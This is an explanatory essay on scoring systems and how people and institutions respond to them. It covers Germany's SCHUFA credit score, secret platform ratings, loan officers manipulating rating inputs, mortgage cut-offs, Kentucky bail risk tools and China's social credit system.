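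A person who wanted the highest possible score would therefore stay in one flat, get a credit card early, and keep their first bank account even if another bank charged less. None of this makes it easier to repay a loan, and the account fees make it slightly harder. If many people kept old accounts only for the points, the age of an account would become a poorer sign of a reliable customer, as Goodhart's law predicts. Time at one address is probably less prone to this, because few people would turn down a job in another city for 63 points, whereas an unused account costs little to keep.

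### What people complained about

*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a review by vzbv, Germany's federation of consumer organisations, examined cases that people brought to local advice centres from March to May 2026. Some said they felt forced to consider their SCHUFA score when choosing providers or signing contracts, so that it would not fall.

One man who regularly compared offers complained that he lost points whenever he switched provider. Another had more than 300,000 euros at hand and no debts, but a score of 695. A third asked what his flat had to do with his finances. People also objected to losing points through credit checks, because the company decides whether to run one. Under SCHUFA's rules, someone who buys on invoice from four new shops in four different months can lose 99 points, more than Clara lost by moving, even if they pay every invoice on time.

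The review is good evidence that some people feel this pressure. However, the federation chose detailed accounts of especially striking cases, and it warns that they do not show how common such problems are, either among people who seek advice or in the general population. The review also gives no figures for contracts that people turned down.

The complaints also don't suggest that these people have internalised the score. The man who switches providers still thinks switching is sensible, and the man with the savings thinks the score is wrong about him. They may comply to get a phone contract or a loan, but they do so under protest. The score still matters to them, since the federation found that people felt that a lower score devalued their finances.

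SCHUFA defends its score mainly on statistical grounds, saying that people who make many credit requests default more often and that any one of the score's twelve facts means little on its own. It also says the new score penalises people less for shopping around. Under the old rules, every credit card request through a comparison site created a separate entry. SCHUFA now combines requests made within 28 days and has cut their weight to around 20%, from 40% in the old score for banks.

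According to SCHUFA's own figures, reported by Huertas, 83% of consumers stayed in the same band when the score changed, 9% rose and 8% fell, mostly from "excellent" to "good". In a country the size of Germany, 8% may still be several million people. SCHUFA's reply is more convincing on comparison shopping than on moving house. Its only answer to the man who asked about his flat is that the correlation exists.

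Younger people have a particular complaint, because they can't have held an account or card for twenty years. For example, a 22-year-old who opened an account with an overdraft at 18, got a credit card a year ago and moved out of his parents' home eight months ago gets 23 points for the account, 23 for the card and 6 for the address. That is 192 below the maximum for those three criteria, so his total can't exceed 807 even with full points on every other criterion. He can still reach the top band, but opening one new bank account would lower his maximum to 772 and put the band out of reach. This fits a consumer advice centre's view, cited in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Ist der neue Schufa-Score ungerecht gegenüber Jüngeren?*, that the complaint of unfairness to the young is only partly right.

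Most Germans probably don't arrange their lives around their SCHUFA score, if only because they rarely look at it. Verivox figures reported by Fiedler (2026) suggest that many people pay little attention to their credit rating. SCHUFA and its app bonify gained more than 900,000 users in the first five weeks of the new score, according to BIIA's *SCHUFA Group revenue grows again in 2025*. That is only a little over 1% of the people in SCHUFA's files.

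### The scores consumers don't see

A person who follows the published rules may be trying to improve a score that the company checking them doesn't use yet. When SCHUFA's new score appeared, about 25% of the companies that had bought the old industry scores were using it. SCHUFA expected that share to reach around half by the end of 2026 and has given companies until the end of 2028 to switch.

Some scores will also remain separate. In September 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that SCHUFA had been selling a special mortgage score since the summer of 2025. According to their findings, summarised in *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026), lenders requested this score about 300 times a week, and some large customers could also buy data from a pool of 40 criteria. SCHUFA replied that it had never promised to offer only one score, and that the new one was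 meant to replace six industry scores.

IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026), a comment in the banking trade press, accepts that lenders need more than one model, because it would be foolish for a bank to judge a 500,000-euro mortgage in the same way as a 5,000-euro loan. It criticizes SCHUFA for advertising complete transparency while selling information that consumers could not see in the same form.

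Clara could therefore put off changing banks for a year to protect her 35 points, then apply for a mortgage and find that the bank uses a score with different weights. She may have given up lower fees for no benefit. Since 20 November 2026 SCHUFA has had to disclose what influences its score most (Schaaf, 2026, *Schufa*), but a list of the main influences is less useful for planning than a full table of points.

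### A rating nobody could explain

Freelancers on an online labour platform had much less information than Clara. In *The Invisible Cage*, Rahman (2021) studied how they coped with a rating whose formula the platform kept secret. He drew on more than three years of interviews, archival data and his own observations as a registered user. He also spoke to clients and read company messages and posts on the platform's discussion forums, according to *How We Respond To Being Judged By Algorithms At Work*, a summary of the research.

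The platform introduced a secret formula to make ratings distinguish more clearly between freelancers. The freelancers knew that clients used the rating to choose whom to hire, so they felt controlled by it. But they could not work out the criteria, so they could not adjust their work to meet them.

Rahman found that freelancers reacted in two main ways. Some experimented, changing what they did on the platform to see whether their rating went up. Others restrained themselves, doing less on the platform to limit what could go wrong. A translator might experiment by trying short jobs for a month and long ones the next, or restrain herself by no longer accepting clients she doesn't know.

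How freelancers reacted depended partly on whether they were high or low performers, how much they needed the platform for work, and whether their rating had already fallen. For example, a translator with a high rating and regular clients elsewhere could wait, but one who had just lost points and needed next month's rent from the platform might have to try something. Many freelancers were very anxious that their rating would drop for no apparent reason, especially those who depended on the platform or whose rating had dropped before.

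Rahman calls this an invisible cage, a form of control in which people can't predict the criteria for success or how they will change. If the translator's rating falls after a long job, she can't tell whether the client was unhappy, long jobs count against her or the company has changed the formula. What she learns from her experiments may also be out of date once the formula next changes.

The study covers a single platform, and its interviews are better evidence of how freelancers reasoned than of how many reacted in each way. It does show that people react to a score even when its formula is secret. The freelancers might spend effort on changes that didn't affect their scores, or turn down work that wouldn't have lowered them. If capable people turn down work, the platform and its clients lose out too.

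### Should a scorer publish its rules?

The usual argument for keeping scoring rules secret is that people would game them, though the Nairobi phone experiment weakened that argument. SCHUFA publishes its rules and wants people to be able to change their scores. It lists "influenceability" among its score's four principles, along with explainability, transparency and fairness.

Published rules also help people find errors. One man in the federation's review discovered that SCHUFA had recorded the wrong age for his address. SCHUFA would correct it only if he bought and supplied an official certificate, but he knew which entry to dispute. A freelancer with a falling rating could not tell whether there was an error.

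However, publishing the rules also makes people consider their credit score in choices they used to make without thinking about it. A man who doesn't know that moving lowers his score moves when he finds a better flat. Once he has seen the table, he may wonder whether to wait until his car loan is approved. The rule on payment defaults also changes his behaviour, but in a useful way, because he pays his bills. Publication therefore makes it more important that the rules reward worthwhile conduct.

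If the rules were secret, Clara would still lose the same 63 points, but she would not know why, and if she guessed wrongly she might change something that never mattered. On balance, people are better off with published rules, even bad ones, because they can object to particular criteria. The complaints about flats and credit cards began as soon as people could see what SCHUFA was counting.

### Showing borrowers their score

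Seeing a score can also improve behaviour. In *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (2021), Tatiana Homonoff, Rourke O'Brien and Abigail Sussman reported a field experiment with more than 400,000 American student-loan borrowers. They told one group by message that their FICO score was available to view. This group made fewer late payments than borrowers who got no such messages, and its members' FICO scores rose.

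This is much stronger evidence that people changed their behaviour than the German complaints are, because the experiment was large and randomised and measured what people did. Payment also improved as scores rose, whereas piggybacking could raise a score sharply without any such improvement.

The researchers surveyed some of the borrowers to find out why. Those who had received the messages were less likely to overestimate their score, which suggests that the messages corrected excessive optimism. A borrower who thought her score was good and learns that it is mediocre has a practical reason to pay on time, since her next loan may be more expensive than she expected. She can do so without coming to see herself as irresponsible, or as responsible once her score recovers.

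The experiment is good evidence that information about a score can change behaviour, but it doesn't show whether that information changed how anyone saw themselves. Some borrowers may well have felt ashamed or proud when they saw the number. But worry, pride or a simple reminder of the loan could each lead to fewer late payments.

### When a label changes self-image

Research on advertising provides direct evidence of a changed self-image. In *An Audience of One* (2016), Christopher Summers, Robert Smith and Rebecca Walker Reczek studied adverts that companies choose for people based on their online behaviour. They argued that such an advert works as an implied label. A person who sees an advert for an environmentally friendly product, and knows that her browsing prompted it, can infer that somebody has classed her as a green consumer.

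In experiments, people adjusted their view of themselves to fit the label that an advert implied. For example, those who thought their own behaviour had prompted an advert for something sophisticated saw themselves as more sophisticated afterwards, which made them more interested in buying the product. People whose advert implied that they were green also became more willing to support an environmental cause.

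The effect depended on people thinking that the advert reflected their own past behaviour, and on that behaviour plausibly fitting the label. Somebody who has never shown any interest in nature is unlikely to feel outdoorsy because of one advert for hiking boots.

AI-driven scores meet the first condition, because they too are inferences from a person's behaviour, and many come with labels. SCHUFA labels its bands "excellent", "good" and so on, and an employer's model might label an applicant "highly reliable". A person who trusts the system could take such a label as new information about who they are. A young applicant with little work experience might be especially likely to do so, though this is a guess.

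A credit score may affect people differently from the labels in the advertising experiments, which were mostly flattering or harmless and could be accepted without consequence. People have a reason to dispute a low credit score because it is unwelcome and has consequences. The man with 300,000 euros disputed his, and his savings gave him independent evidence that the label was wrong. A score of 767 is also harder to turn into a description of oneself than the word "green".

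The stakes can also make internalisation harder to detect. If a freelancer says she has become a more responsive person since the platform began rating her, she may mean it or may have learned what to say to clients. The AI assessment studies had the same problem.

The evidence that AI scores change self-image is therefore thin. The German review recorded complaints, the FICO experiment measured payments, and the advertising experiments did not involve scores. Rahman found anxiety and a loss of control among freelancers, but they could hardly adopt criteria they could not identify, even if some came to treat the number itself as a measure of their worth. The publisher's description of Rahman's later book, *Inside the Invisible Cage*, extends the argument to generative AI, but only as an implication of the platform research.

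In a better test, researchers would give people an AI rating of some trait, such as reliability, and choose at random who received a high one. Months later, when the rating no longer affected anything, they would ask these people how they saw themselves and observe how they behaved where nobody was scoring them. If those with high ratings still kept their appointments more often, a wish to protect their rating could not easily explain it. Such a study would be awkward to run because the researchers would have to mislead some people about their own character for months.

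## How do the institutions that use scores change?

Scoring tends to move discretion to the people who enter the data, set the cut-off or can override the result. For example, a loan officer who must follow a score still fills in the form used to calculate it, and a judge who receives a risk score may be free to ignore it.

### Loan officers who tried again

Banks have used scoring partly to stop loan officers from misjudging applicants or favouring friends. A theoretical model by the economist Inderst suggests that scoring could also let a bank pay its officers well for bringing in business without lowering the quality of its loans. This is because scoring relies on hard information, meaning facts that other people can check.

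Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, found otherwise at a major European bank. They studied 242,011 consumer loan applications handled by 5,634 loan officers between May 2008 and June 2010. The bank's system rated applicants from 1 (best) to 24 (worst), using a SCHUFA score, facts such as age, and the applicant's income, expenses, assets and debts. The bank rejected anyone rated worse than 14 until January 2009, when it grew worried about the economy and tightened the cut-off to 11.

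Loan officers could not overrule a rejection, but they could change the data and ask for a new rating. They had an incentive to do so, because a bonus of up to 25% of their salary depended on the loans they made and not on whether customers repaid. The bank also ranked officers every week and kept their targets the same when it tightened the cut-off.

In May 2009, for example, an officer entered a loan application for 4,000 euros from a customer with debts of 23,000 euros and a monthly income of 1,900. The rating was 12, one step too low to pass. The officer raised the income to 1,950 and cut the debts to 10,000, and the application passed. The officer then changed the debts to 19,000, and the application failed again. The officer put them back to 10,000 and booked the loan.

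Loan officers made more attempts at rating an application when the first attempt failed. After the cut-off changed, applications first rated 11 averaged 1.93 attempts, and those first rated 12 averaged 2.76. Under the old cut-off, the jump had come between 14 and 15. When Berg and colleagues controlled for differences between customers, loans and officers, a failed first attempt still raised the number of attempts by roughly 30%.

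Some of these changes could have been honest corrections, so the researchers checked which borrowers defaulted within a year. Among loans approved with a rating of exactly 11 under the new rule, the default rate was 10.1% if the officer had made more than two attempts and 7.8% otherwise. There was no such gap among loans rated 9, where applicants didn't need a better rating to be approved. Defaults were also more common when officers re-entered data quickly or reduced a customer's debts and costs. Officers needed documents to add income, but they could remove a debt by not entering it.

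The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt. Berg and colleagues found the earlier attempts in a risk-management database that the bank rarely used and that officers generally didn't know about. An inspector who looked only at the official record would have seen an acceptable customer and a correctly calculated rating.

The published version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), estimated that the loan officers' incentives lowered the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. Manipulation was widespread, and officers with poor sales did more of it towards the end of the year.

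A second check can help, but loan officers can adapt to it. In one set of 75,000 mortgage applications, involving a risk manager cut default rates by more than half. In another setting, officers proposed more favorable ratings when a colleague had to approve them, and the colleagues expected this and marked the ratings down. The extra step did not make the ratings more informative.

### Above and below 620

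The suspicious activity at the European bank concerned applicants who had just missed the cut-off, whereas economists studying the American mortgage market of the 2000s found something odd about borrowers who had just cleared one.

By then, lenders securitised most of their subprime mortgages, bundling the loans and selling investors a claim on the payments. Investors relied on hard information, above all the FICO score. The government-backed mortgage buyers Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had warned lenders against lending to borrowers with scores below 620, and that cutoff became a common rule of thumb.

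Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2007), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, compared loans on either side of the 620 line, using more than a million mortgages from 2001 to 2006. They concentrated on low-documentation loans, for which borrowers supplied little proof of their finances. More than twice as many of these securitised loans had scores just above 620 as just below it. Borrowers just above the line should have been very slightly safer, but they defaulted more often. Their default rate was higher by about half a percentage point to one point, which is 10% to 25% of the 5% average.

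Keys and colleagues blamed a loss of soft information, knowledge that is hard to pass on, such as how secure a borrower's job seems. Gathering it takes effort, and a lender has little reason to make that effort if investors readily buy a loan to a borrower with a score of 621. At 619 the lender may have to keep the loan, so it asks more questions and turns away some of the people likely to default.

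Full-documentation loans fitted this explanation. Their cut-off was 600, and there were again about twice as many securitised loans just above it as just below it, but default rates hardly differed between the two groups. The borrower's finances were already documented, so a lender that asked fewer questions missed less information.

Bubb and Kaufman offered a different explanation in *Securitization and Moral Hazard* (2011). Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had told lenders to use credit score cut-offs to decide how carefully to examine an application, and had built these cut-offs into underwriting software. Under this explanation, lenders would ask fewer questions of applicants who scored above 620, even for loans they meant to keep.

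Keys and colleagues' main dataset contained only securitised loans, so they could not tell from it whether the chance of selling a loan rose at a credit score of 620. Bubb and Kaufman used data that also included loans the lenders had kept. The number of loans and the default rate both jumped at 620 and 660, but the share of loans sold did not. They concluded that the jump in defaults was not evidence that securitisation had made lenders careless.

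Keys and colleagues argued that their critics had mixed two separate markets, one for loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and one for loans sold to private investors. Bubb and Kaufman replied that the markets were not separate, because 18% of the loans in their main sample for 2003 to 2007 had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. Using data on both sold and kept loans, Keys, Seru and Vig later found again, in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (2012), that securitisation had affected how lenders screened low-documentation subprime borrowers.

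Bubb and Kaufman's objection to the original test is strong, because the test depends on loans being easier to sell above a credit score of 620. But both sides accept that lenders examined applicants who passed the cut-off less closely. A cut-off can therefore affect how much a lender learns about an applicant as well as whether it approves the loan.

### A model that stopped working

A model built on a lender's old loans can fail when the lender stops gathering soft information, the details about a borrower that are hard to record as data. Rajan, Seru and Vig, in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, studied securitised subprime mortgages issued between 1997 and 2006. As securitisation grew, interest rates on new loans depended increasingly on hard information, such as credit scores. A statistical model fitted to the earlier period, when lenders sold fewer of their loans, predicted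 too few defaults among later loans. Its predictions were worst for borrowers for whom soft information mattered most, such as those with little documentation or low FICO scores.

Suppose 100 applicants have identical files, but 20 of them have insecure jobs that the files don't mention. Ten of those 20 would default, as would 4 of the other 80. A careful lender asks applicants about their work and rejects the 20, so 5% of its borrowers default. A model fitted to its records estimates a 5% risk for such a file. Later, a lender that plans to sell its loans stops asking and accepts everyone, and 14% default. The applicants and their files are the same, but the 5% estimate no longer holds because it depended on unrecorded conversations about work.

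In most examples of performative prediction, the population changes because the people being scored react, but here the lenders' behaviour was enough to change it. A lender could refit the model to the new loans, but only after people had defaulted. Falling house prices also contributed to the defaults of those years and may have hit weak borrowers hardest, so lenders' neglect of soft information probably doesn't explain all of the model's error.

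### Kentucky's judges

American judges often have to decide within minutes whether a defendant must put up money to stay out of jail before trial. In August 2018 a judge in Kentucky set bail at $7,500 for Keith White, who faced drug, gun and traffic charges. He could not pay and spent 83 days in jail awaiting trial. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes his case and reproduces the points table that Kentucky used from March 2011 to July 2013 to predict whether a defendant would miss court or commit another crime.

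| Fact about the defendant | Points |
|---|---|
| New charge while another case is pending | 7 |
| Earlier conviction for felony escape | 3 |
| No verified local address for the past 12 months | 2 |
| Warrant or earlier failure to appear in court for a felony or misdemeanour | 2 |
| Earlier misdemeanour convictions | 2 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 |
| No verified means of support | 1 |
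| Current charge is a serious felony (class A, B or C) | 1 |
| Earlier failure to appear for a criminal traffic violation | 1 |
| Earlier felony convictions | 1 |
| Earlier convictions for violent crime | 1 |
| On probation or parole for a felony | 1 |

A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Judges heard only the risk level, so they could not tell a 13 from a 6. For example, a defendant with a pending case, earlier misdemeanours, a drug problem and a missed court date would have 13 points and count as a moderate risk. If nobody could verify his address, he would have 15 and count as high risk.

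In June 2011, a new state law recommended that judges set no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. About 90% of cases fell into those two groups, but in the months before the law, judges had set no money bail in only 32% of them. The points and risk levels stayed the same, so *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) could separate the effect of recommending a decision from that of predicting a risk.

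Decisions to set no money bail rose by about 50% among low- and moderate-risk defendants. Part of this increase may have come from the law requiring judges to consider risk levels that some had ignored. After accounting for this, Albright estimated that the recommendation alone increased such decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk.

Albright's explanation is that the law let judges who released moderate-risk defendants share any blame with the legislature. If a released defendant commits a crime, everyone can see the judge's mistake, but nobody can tell whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well outside. The results fit this account, though some judges may simply have wanted to do what the legislature asked.

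Some of the change did not last. Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar who studied the reform before Albright did, found that it only slightly increased the number of people released before trial, and that judges gradually returned to their old habits. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) stress that the effects of scoring tools depend on how judges use them.

### Same score, different judge

The recommendation also helped white defendants more than black ones. In an earlier version of the study, Albright (2024) estimated that the recommendation raised the share who got no money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for black defendants. Before the law, black and white defendants with low or moderate scores had received similar treatment.

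Most of the gap came from differences in how judges responded to the law. When Albright accounted for these differences, the gap shrank by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Judges with a higher share of black defendants followed the recommendation less often. When that share was ten percentage points higher, a judge's response to the law was about four points smaller.

Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places may have felt less protected from criticism. Other differences between urban and rural counties might also explain the pattern, since the link with race was no longer statistically significant once Albright controlled for whether a county was rural. Either way, giving everyone with the same score the same recommendation led to unequal treatment across the state, even though individual judges may have treated black and white defendants in their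 own courts alike.

Officials may also override a score because they are applying a principle that it leaves out. In Virginia, judges who saw risk scores at sentencing still tended to be lenient with young offenders, despite their high risk of reoffending. Courts have long considered young people less to blame for what they do, but a tool designed to predict reoffending treats youth as a sign of higher risk.

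When the aim is only to predict misconduct before trial, most judges are poor at choosing when to override an algorithm's recommendation. In one study of bail decisions, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those judges did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they used relevant information it lacked. A ban on overrides would therefore prevent many mistakes but also some of the best decisions.

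### Recording a score and working around it

The law schools could not decouple their daily work from their public rankings, but staff who use an internal score have more freedom to do so. In *Algorithms in Practice* (2017), the sociologist Angèle Christin compared web newsrooms with criminal courts and found decoupling in both. Journalists and legal professionals used algorithms differently from how managers or reformers had intended, and they limited the algorithms' influence by openly criticising them, dragging their feet or gaming the numbers.

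Kentucky's law shows why such a gap is hard to close. It required judges to consider the risk level, but a judge could hear "moderate risk" on the phone and then decide as before. Even Albright could not tell from the court data which information judges had discussed, and could only estimate that they used risk levels in about 80% of cases before the law.

Judges can also use a score to justify a decision they already favour. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, studied judges in American pretrial hearings and found that they deferred to scores selectively, with their own reputations in mind. Feiner (2024) reported the findings under the headline *Judges are using algorithms to justify doing what they already want*. A judge can cite the score when it supports her decision and her own experience when it doesn't, so she can give a respectable reason for either decision.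 The defendant can't tell from that reason whether the score affected the decision.

### Who chooses the cut-off?

The power to set a cut-off, or to attach a recommendation to it, can matter more than the formula. Kentucky's legislature changed thousands of bail decisions without changing the formula. It could have set the cut-off at 10 instead of 13, and the same predictions would have supported that choice just as well. Changes to recommendations can also lead to more detention. When American immigration authorities stopped their risk tool from recommending release, release rates fell by half, although the tool's predictions changed at the same time and may explain part of the drop.

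A rule that applies only to the formula would therefore not cover much of what happened in these cases. An auditor could have approved the European bank's rating model while officers were deleting debts, and Kentucky's points table while judges in some counties were following it more closely than judges in others. To find the problem, the auditor would have needed records of every rating attempt and each judge's overrides, and an explanation of who set the cut-off and why.

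Language models could make repeated attempts even easier. A recruiter who wants to interview a particular candidate can reword the question, leave out a page of the CV or ask the model again until the rating is high enough. If the employer stores only the final rating, its records, like the bank's, will not include the earlier attempts.

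## What was China's social credit system, and how did people respond to it?

China's social credit system is a collection of government records, blacklists and local points schemes. Officials use it to reward or punish people and organisations according to how well they obey laws, keep contracts and comply with court judgments. Most of it deals with companies. China has never had a national score for every citizen, although many people elsewhere believe it has.

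The State Council, China's cabinet, published the plan for the system in 2014 and aimed to build it by 2020. According to Brookings' *China's Orwellian social credit score isn't real*, no national document defines "social credit", but it essentially means compliance with legal duties. Neither the 2014 plan nor later national rules mention a score for citizens, according to an article on the legal website Verfassungsblog. The system mainly combines records that officials already had, such as fines, permits and licences, and publishes some of them for a limited time.

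Very little of China's social credit system is AI-driven scoring. In *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, the German research institute MERICS called it the least digitised of China's high-tech monitoring programmes.

### The blacklists

Chinese authorities keep about 40 kinds of national blacklist for serious offenders. The National Development and Reform Commission's *全国公共信用信息基础目录（2025 年版）* (2025), the official catalogue of credit data, lists them all. Most cover a particular trade or duty, such as paying migrant workers, reporting statistics honestly or delivering parcels. A few target private individuals, including people who evade military service or abuse public housing.

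The courts keep the list that affects individuals most. It names people who evade judgments, usually by not paying a debt. People on it can't fly, take high-speed trains, stay in four- or five-star hotels or send their children to expensive private schools. The National Development and Reform Commission's *全国失信惩戒措施基础清单（2025 年版）* (2025), the official list of penalties, also bars them from becoming civil servants or bidding for government contracts.

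The courts' list grew every year until 2024. That year the courts added 2.46 million names, 23.4% fewer than the year before, and 2.82 million people got off the list by repairing their records, according to court figures in a commentary carried by Zhitong Finance (2025). Zhang (2026) said in *最高人民法院工作报告*, the annual report of China's highest court, that the list shrank by another 5.2% in 2025. The share of civil judgments that people obeyed without enforcement rose by 2.7 percentage points.

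These figures don't show that blacklisting makes people pay. The courts now leave out debtors who have no assets and give others a grace period, so the list could shrink even if nobody paid more. They also convicted 4,461 people of refusing to comply with judgments in 2025, which may have frightened others into paying. Some debtors still try to get around the spending limits. One had them lifted temporarily by claiming to need medical treatment, then went abroad to gamble.

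The evidence on companies is no better. China Daily's *Market entities' credit performance up* (2026) reported that the tax authorities rated 47.11 million businesses as creditworthy in 2026, 8.6% more than the year before. But the total number of businesses they rated grew by almost 10%, to 54.67 million, so the creditworthy share fell slightly, from about 87% to 86%.

### Points for good behaviour

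In China, 19 out of about 330 cities score their residents, according to SCCEI's *Assessing China’s “National Model” Social Credit System*, a summary from a Stanford research centre. It describes a study by Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas, the sociologist who called some uses of credit scores "off-label". They examined the rules of one city, which they call Meritown, and interviewed more than 100 residents and officials there between 2019 and 2022.

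Every adult in Meritown starts with 1,000 points and belongs to one of eight classes, from AAA to D. The 2019 rulebook had 124 rules for rewards and 265 for penalties, and officials later added more. Traffic police and banks supply some of the data, and neighbourhood committees report everyday behaviour, such as how people put out their rubbish.

| Behaviour | Points |
|---|---|
| Helping with disease control during the pandemic | +100 |
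| 300 hours of volunteer work | +50 |
| Abusing a family member | −50 |
| Heading a company that goes bankrupt | −50 |
| Working as a private tutor while teaching at a public school | −20 |
| Not wearing a mask during the pandemic | −10 |

The scoring crudely puts very different acts on a single scale, so a man who loses points for abusing his wife can win them back by volunteering. People in the top class get modest rewards, such as a discount on heating bills, but people in class D face police monitoring.

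About two thirds of the penalties were for conduct that the law already punished. The rest let local officials punish conduct that was legal. For example, 67% of the political offences involved petitioning the local government, which Chinese law allows but officials dislike. The rules also favoured urban residents over rural ones. Rural residents faced 28% of the penalties but had only 6% of the opportunities for rewards, while urban residents faced 12% of the penalties and had 48% of the opportunities.

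Public servants had to earn bonus points every year to remain eligible for promotion, and from 2020 they could do so only by volunteering. This gave them a strong reason to log hours, whether or not the work helped anyone. The study analysed the rules more closely than their effects and doesn't show how much residents' behaviour changed.

In other cities, residents can choose whether to take part, and a good score brings cheaper bus fares or lets them borrow library books without a deposit. The Motherboard website reported that local rewards were too trivial to excite many people. MERICS's *China's social credit systems are highly popular now* reports that in a survey by the political scientist Genia Kostka, 43% of respondents lived in a place with a government pilot, but only 11% of those knew it. That is less than 5% of all respondents, so these pilots probably changed few people's behaviour.

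### How the story of a national score spread

In *China's social credit score*, Brussee collected claims from European parliamentary debates and online commentary, including one that people whose score drops to 950 must undergo re-education. The Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung, a German political foundation, wrote that China had announced that every citizen and business would have a score by 2020.

Such accounts often merged separate practices into what looked like a single national system. A few cities gave residents points, the courts stopped debtors from flying, and private companies such as Alibaba ran their own trust ratings. The official vocabulary adds to the confusion, because a Chinese organisation's "unified social credit code" is only its registration number. Some stories were false, including one that top universities in Beijing had rejected students because their parents were on the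 courts' list. The limit on expensive private schools is real and may have made that story easier to believe.

Chenchen Zhang, a political scientist, told Motherboard that the story appealed to people because it drew on two older images, of Asia as futuristic and of China as the authoritarian opposite of Western democracies. The idea of a machine that scores a billion people fits both images, and it probably influenced the EU's ban on social scoring.

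### Why so many people approved

In Kostka's survey of Chinese citizens, 80% said they approved of social credit, 19% were neutral and 1% disapproved. *China's social credit systems and public opinion* (Kostka, 2019) reports the strongest approval among older people and among wealthier, better-educated and urban residents. Kostka had expected people like these to worry most about privacy, but they associated social credit with benefits and more honest dealings. Three quarters of respondents thought Chinese society had a problem with trust, she wrote in FES's *Closing Regulatory Loopholes or Imposing Total Control?*. Most assumed the intelligence services could get their data anyway.

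People in an authoritarian state may hide their real opinions from a pollster. Writing for Good Authority, a political science website, Kostka argued that this was less likely because follow-up interviews had produced similar answers. But people who are afraid to speak may hide their opinions in an interview too. Most respondents had also never been part of a government scheme, as far as they knew, so they were judging an idea, or perhaps a private company's rating on their phone.

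What people know about the system affects their opinion of it. In *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, Xu, Kostka and Cao ran an experiment with 750 college students. Telling them that the state could use social credit for repression reduced support by 12%, according to SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China’s Social Credit System*. Few people would learn this from state media, since only 2.8% of 650 state media reports included anything negative about the system.

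In a 2022 study, published before the one on Meritown, Liu found that Communist Party members and others with close ties to the state were less likely to support the system's surveillance and punishments. SCCEI's *Who Supports Social Credit Systems in China?* suggests that some of them resent the extra scrutiny but lack the power to avoid it. In Meritown, for instance, government staff could lose points for playing cards at work.

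### Buying awards and clean records

The clearest gaming took place under points systems separate from social credit, which some of China's largest cities use to decide which newcomers can get permanent local residence status, or hukou. This status gives access to local schools and other public services. The points systems led to widespread fraud and fabricated records.

Some cities gave applicants points for awards from the government or other public bodies. A black market then reportedly developed in which intermediaries charged a fee to have these awards issued irregularly. Because the awards came from real public bodies, a clerk could confirm that a certificate was authentic and add up the points correctly without detecting the corruption.

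Kleinberg and Raghavan's condition explains why this rule failed. The award was meant to reward service to the city, but buying one was much easier than earning it. The stakes were also far higher than in the voluntary schemes, since a family might bribe an official for a place at a local school, while hardly anyone would do so for a cheaper bus ticket.

A similar trade exists around loan records, which the People's Bank of China, the central bank, keeps in a separate database. In December 2025 the bank announced in its *中国人民银行关于实施一次性信用修复政策有关安排的通知* (2025) that it would, as a one-off, hide late payments of up to 10,000 yuan each from 2020 to 2025 if the borrower repaid in full by 31 March 2026. Borrowers didn't have to apply. Yet Huanqiu's *4%债务抽成“代清逾期”“修复信用”?* reported that agencies offered to clear bad records for 4% or 5% of a person's total debt, and that one wanted half of its fee in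 advance.

### How the state narrowed its own system

By 2021 the Chinese government had recognised that local officials were applying the word "credit" too broadly. It began to publish two national lists, one of the data that may go into credit records and one of the penalties that may follow. The current editions date from 2026 and are valid for two years, according to GMT8 Press' *National Development and Reform Commission* (2026). They contain 13 categories of data and 14 kinds of penalty.

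Under the 2025 editions, officials could not put unlisted information into credit records or invent their own penalties. But national laws, local regulations, and documents from the Communist Party or the State Council could add to either list. Private organisations could also lawfully collect data outside the catalogue.

New rules for repairing a credit record took effect on 1 April 2026. The Wugang Social Credit System Leading Group Office's *关于转发《信用修复管理办法》的通知* (2026) reproduces them in full. Under these rules, authorities normally don't publish minor offences, and can publish them for three months at most. They publish ordinary offences for three months to a year and serious ones for one to three years. The national credit website should not, in principle, publish records about individuals.

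Suppose the authorities suspend a restaurant company's licence over dirty kitchens, which counts as a serious offence. After a year, if the company has fixed the problem and met its other obligations, it can apply to have the record removed. It must publicly promise that its evidence is true. The company should normally get a reply within ten working days, and the website may not charge a fee. If the company never applies, the website stops publishing the record after three years.

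Individual blacklists have also become more precise. Since 1 October 2026, the financial regulator has had to tell people before it blacklists them and let them respond (Ni, 2026, *严重失信主体名单管理制度出台 金融信用监管闭环加快形成*). The grounds for blacklisting include obtaining a loan by fraud or a licence by bribery. People who meet certain conditions can apply to leave the list after a year.

The state is narrowing the system's rules but keeping the system. In March 2025 the General Offices of the CPC Central Committee and the State Council called for it to cover every type of organisation, including government bodies that break their promises (*中共中央办公厅 国务院办公厅关于健全社会信用体系的意见*, 2025). A year later the State Council published a plan for a unified evaluation of companies' credit, described in Lexis China's *State Council Issues Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System* (2026). This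 evaluation of businesses is the closest China has come to a national score.

### Do catalogues work better than a ban?

Supporters of catalogues argue that they are clearer than a general ban. If a law forbids "unjustified" treatment, officials and courts must decide in each case what that means. With a catalogue, an official can look up whether an item is allowed, and a citizen who finds an unlisted item in her record knows what to object to. The government can also keep useful lists, such as the one of employers who don't pay their workers, and revise the catalogue when new problems appear. Fixed lists of data stop a learned model from searching for unexpected patterns, but a regulator worried about hidden connections between parts of people's lives may welcome that.

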